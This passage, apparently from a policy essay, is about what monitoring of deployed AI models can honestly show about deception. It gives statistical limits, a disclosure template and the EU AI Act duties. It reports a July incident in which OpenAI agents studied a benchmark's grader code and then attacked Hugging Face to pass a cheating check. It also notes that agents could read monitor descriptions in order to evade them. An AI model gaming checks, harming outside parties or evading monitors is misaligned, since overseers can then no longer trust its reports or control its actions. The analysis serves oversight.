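The bound never reaches zero, however large n becomes, so monitoring can't certify that a state was absent. It can show that the state was probably rare in the traffic the monitor covered. Monitoring also gives evidence only about occurrences of a state, not about a disposition to enter it. A chatbot disposed to lie about refunds would produce no deceptive activations in a month when nobody asked for a refund. No count of conversations therefore supports a company's claim that its chatbot "has no intention to deceive," and such a count is even further from showing whether the model feels anything.

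The bottom row of the table covers forms of deception that nobody has tested. The monitor may catch some of them, but without a measured sensitivity to put into the formula, the company can't calculate a bound. To make an honest claim, the company should name the tested forms and leave out the rest. An incident involving an untested form would then show that the claim was narrow, but not that it was false.

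The easiest limit to understand is that a monitor misses any use of the model outside its scope. Judging by what happened in July, this limit is also easy to overlook. A company writing a coverage claim usually thinks about its product, but the people who run its training, internal tests and pilot projects may use the same model with other software. A list of every place the model runs, monitored or not, is therefore a better starting point than a list of monitors.

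A model's conduct can change when it is given different tasks, even if the model itself doesn't change. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These were 22 percent of the tasks but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. A company could have monitored the same model for months on tasks it could finish quickly, recorded no trouble, and been surprised by its conduct when someone gave it tasks it couldn't solve. A claim about November should therefore use the past tense and describe the work the model was doing as well as give its version number.

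### A template

The template below puts these points into eight fields. The company fills it in after a test, for whoever has to rely on the result, whereas an evaluator fills in Gao's contract beforehand to set what the test will measure. All the figures in the template are invented.

| Field | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State and definition | The state, in words that say what counts and what doesn't | Giving a false departure time in order to make the customer believe it; excludes mistakes and role play |
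| Instrument | What the monitor reads, and what happens after an alarm | A probe on the chatbot's activations; staff read every flagged conversation within a day |
| Tests passed | Which rival explanations the tests ruled out, and which they didn't | Low scores for mistakes and role play; a specific effect from steering; no test on misleading omissions |
| Threshold and error rates | Both error rates on fresh cases, with their numbers and the alarm unit | Caught 120 of 200 deceptive conversations; flagged 10 of 2,000 honest ones |
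| Traffic covered | The number scored, the total and the period | 850,000 of 1,000,000 conversations, 1 to 30 November 2026 |
| Model version and date | The version, system prompt and tools, and when the evidence expires | Version 4, with the November prompt; valid until 31 January or the next update |
| Known gaps | Unmonitored uses and untested forms | Partner apps; staff's test version; languages other than English |
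| Who checked | Who did what, with what access, and what they did not verify | A university group repeated the tests on version 4 but did not check the traffic figures |

The last field needs more than the reviewer's name. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* gives most of what a reader would want to know about the review by METR and Redwood. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices supplied by OpenAI and could see internal code and documents. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI and published a short summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details. They had not verified the fixes for the flaws they found. "Independently reviewed" would be accurate but would omit the limits that determine how far a reader can rely on the review.

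With the template filled in, the company can replace its original sentence with a claim that matches its evidence. If it has little more than server records, it can describe what it does:

> In November 2026, software scored 85 percent of customers' conversations with version 4 of our chatbot. It did not score conversations in partner apps. Staff read every flagged conversation within a day. We have not measured how many false or misleading replies the software misses.

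A company that has tested the monitor on a behaviour can go further without mentioning a state:

> The software flags departure times that contradict the timetable the chatbot has just looked up. In fresh tests, it caught 120 of 200 conversations with such errors and flagged 10 of 2,000 without them. In November, staff confirmed 30 cases in the 850,000 conversations it scored. If it works as well in live use as in our tests, about 50 of those conversations contained such errors. We have no estimate for the 150,000 conversations it did not score.

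The strongest version is about deception itself:

> We define deception as giving a false departure time in order to make a customer believe it. Our monitor and staff together caught 120 of 200 test conversations in which we had independently established deception. The monitor's scores stayed low for honest mistakes and role play, and altering the signal it reads changed how often the chatbot gave false times. In November, staff found an innocent cause for every false time they confirmed. If real deception is as easy to catch as our test cases, and cases are independent, deception occurred in fewer than about 1 in 170,000 of the 850,000 conversations we monitored, with 95 percent confidence. This claim does not cover misleading omissions, partner apps or later versions of the chatbot.

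None of the three claims uses the words "would know". The middle one is probably the most useful to a customer, since she misses her train whether or not the chatbot meant to mislead her. The strongest requires 200 confirmed cases of strategic deception, and researchers have found it very hard to confirm any. Until they do, a company that publishes a claim this strong should be ready to explain how it confirmed its cases.

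### What NIST and the EU ask for

Public rules require much less than this. NIST AI 800-4, a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on the difficulties of monitoring deployed AI systems, imposes no duties on companies. A company can use the report to look for problems it has missed, but can't offer it as proof that its monitoring is adequate.

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to set up and document post-market monitoring in proportion to the system's risks. The provider must work from a written plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation, and must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities. The travel chatbot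 is probably not a high-risk system, so these articles would not apply to it.

For systems the articles apply to, most of the template's fields fit naturally in the plan. But the articles are about performance, compliance and harm. They don't require a provider to infer what a model believes or intends, and they set no minimum for the share of traffic monitored or the share of failures caught. A provider could satisfy Article 72 with a well-designed programme of logs, complaints and audits, but it would be wrong to present compliance as evidence about deception.

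The Act seems to have a gap similar to the one in OpenAI's monitoring. Küsters argues that the Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a system reaches the market. The Next Web also reports that the European rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work in the incident. If they are right, a company could meet all its duties after deployment without having to monitor, or report on, the evaluations in which this incident began. A statement that a company "monitors its systems in line with the AI Act" would therefore not show whether it monitors its most capable models before release.

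### Whether so much detail deters monitoring

A company might object that it will be punished for its candour. After METR quantified OpenAI's coverage, CNA could report that "only" 75 to 94 percent of the traffic was eligible. A competitor that monitored half as much and published nothing would not have attracted such a report. Lawyers can quote a list of known gaps after an accident, attackers can use it to evade monitoring, and a small company may decide that it's cheaper not to monitor at all.

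The concern about attackers is justified, and it applies to the models too. During the July incident, some agents found the published paper and code for ExploitGym and learned how its grader checked for cheating. OpenAI reports that many then kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the grader didn't make. An agent with internet access could read a description of a monitor just as easily. A company therefore has good reason not to publish its exact threshold, the layer its probe reads, or instructions for reaching an unmonitored interface.

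The company can still publish the error rates, the share of traffic covered and the general kind of gap, and give the rest to an outside reviewer. METR and Redwood's two reports followed roughly this pattern. The public then has to trust the reviewer, which is harder when the company can remove passages and the reviewer can't say which ones. METR and Redwood expect more transparency in future exercises.

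The worry about cost mostly disappears if the evidence only has to be strong enough for the claim being made. A small company that uses a monitor to decide which conversations to read first doesn't need to make a public claim about it, and can start right away with an unproven probe. The weakest of the three versions above requires little more than a count of conversations and a list of the places where the chatbot runs. The company needs the expensive tests only if it claims to know what its model believes or intends.

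Unfair comparisons are harder to deal with. As long as disclosure is voluntary, companies that measure their gaps will look worse than those that don't, and some will respond by measuring less. Customers and regulators can reduce this effect by asking every supplier for the same eight fields and treating a blank as a gap of unknown size. Having gaps measured can also lead companies to fix them. OpenAI's staff had identified the gap in Codex monitoring before the outside researchers arrived, and Cross reports that they fixed it during the exercise.
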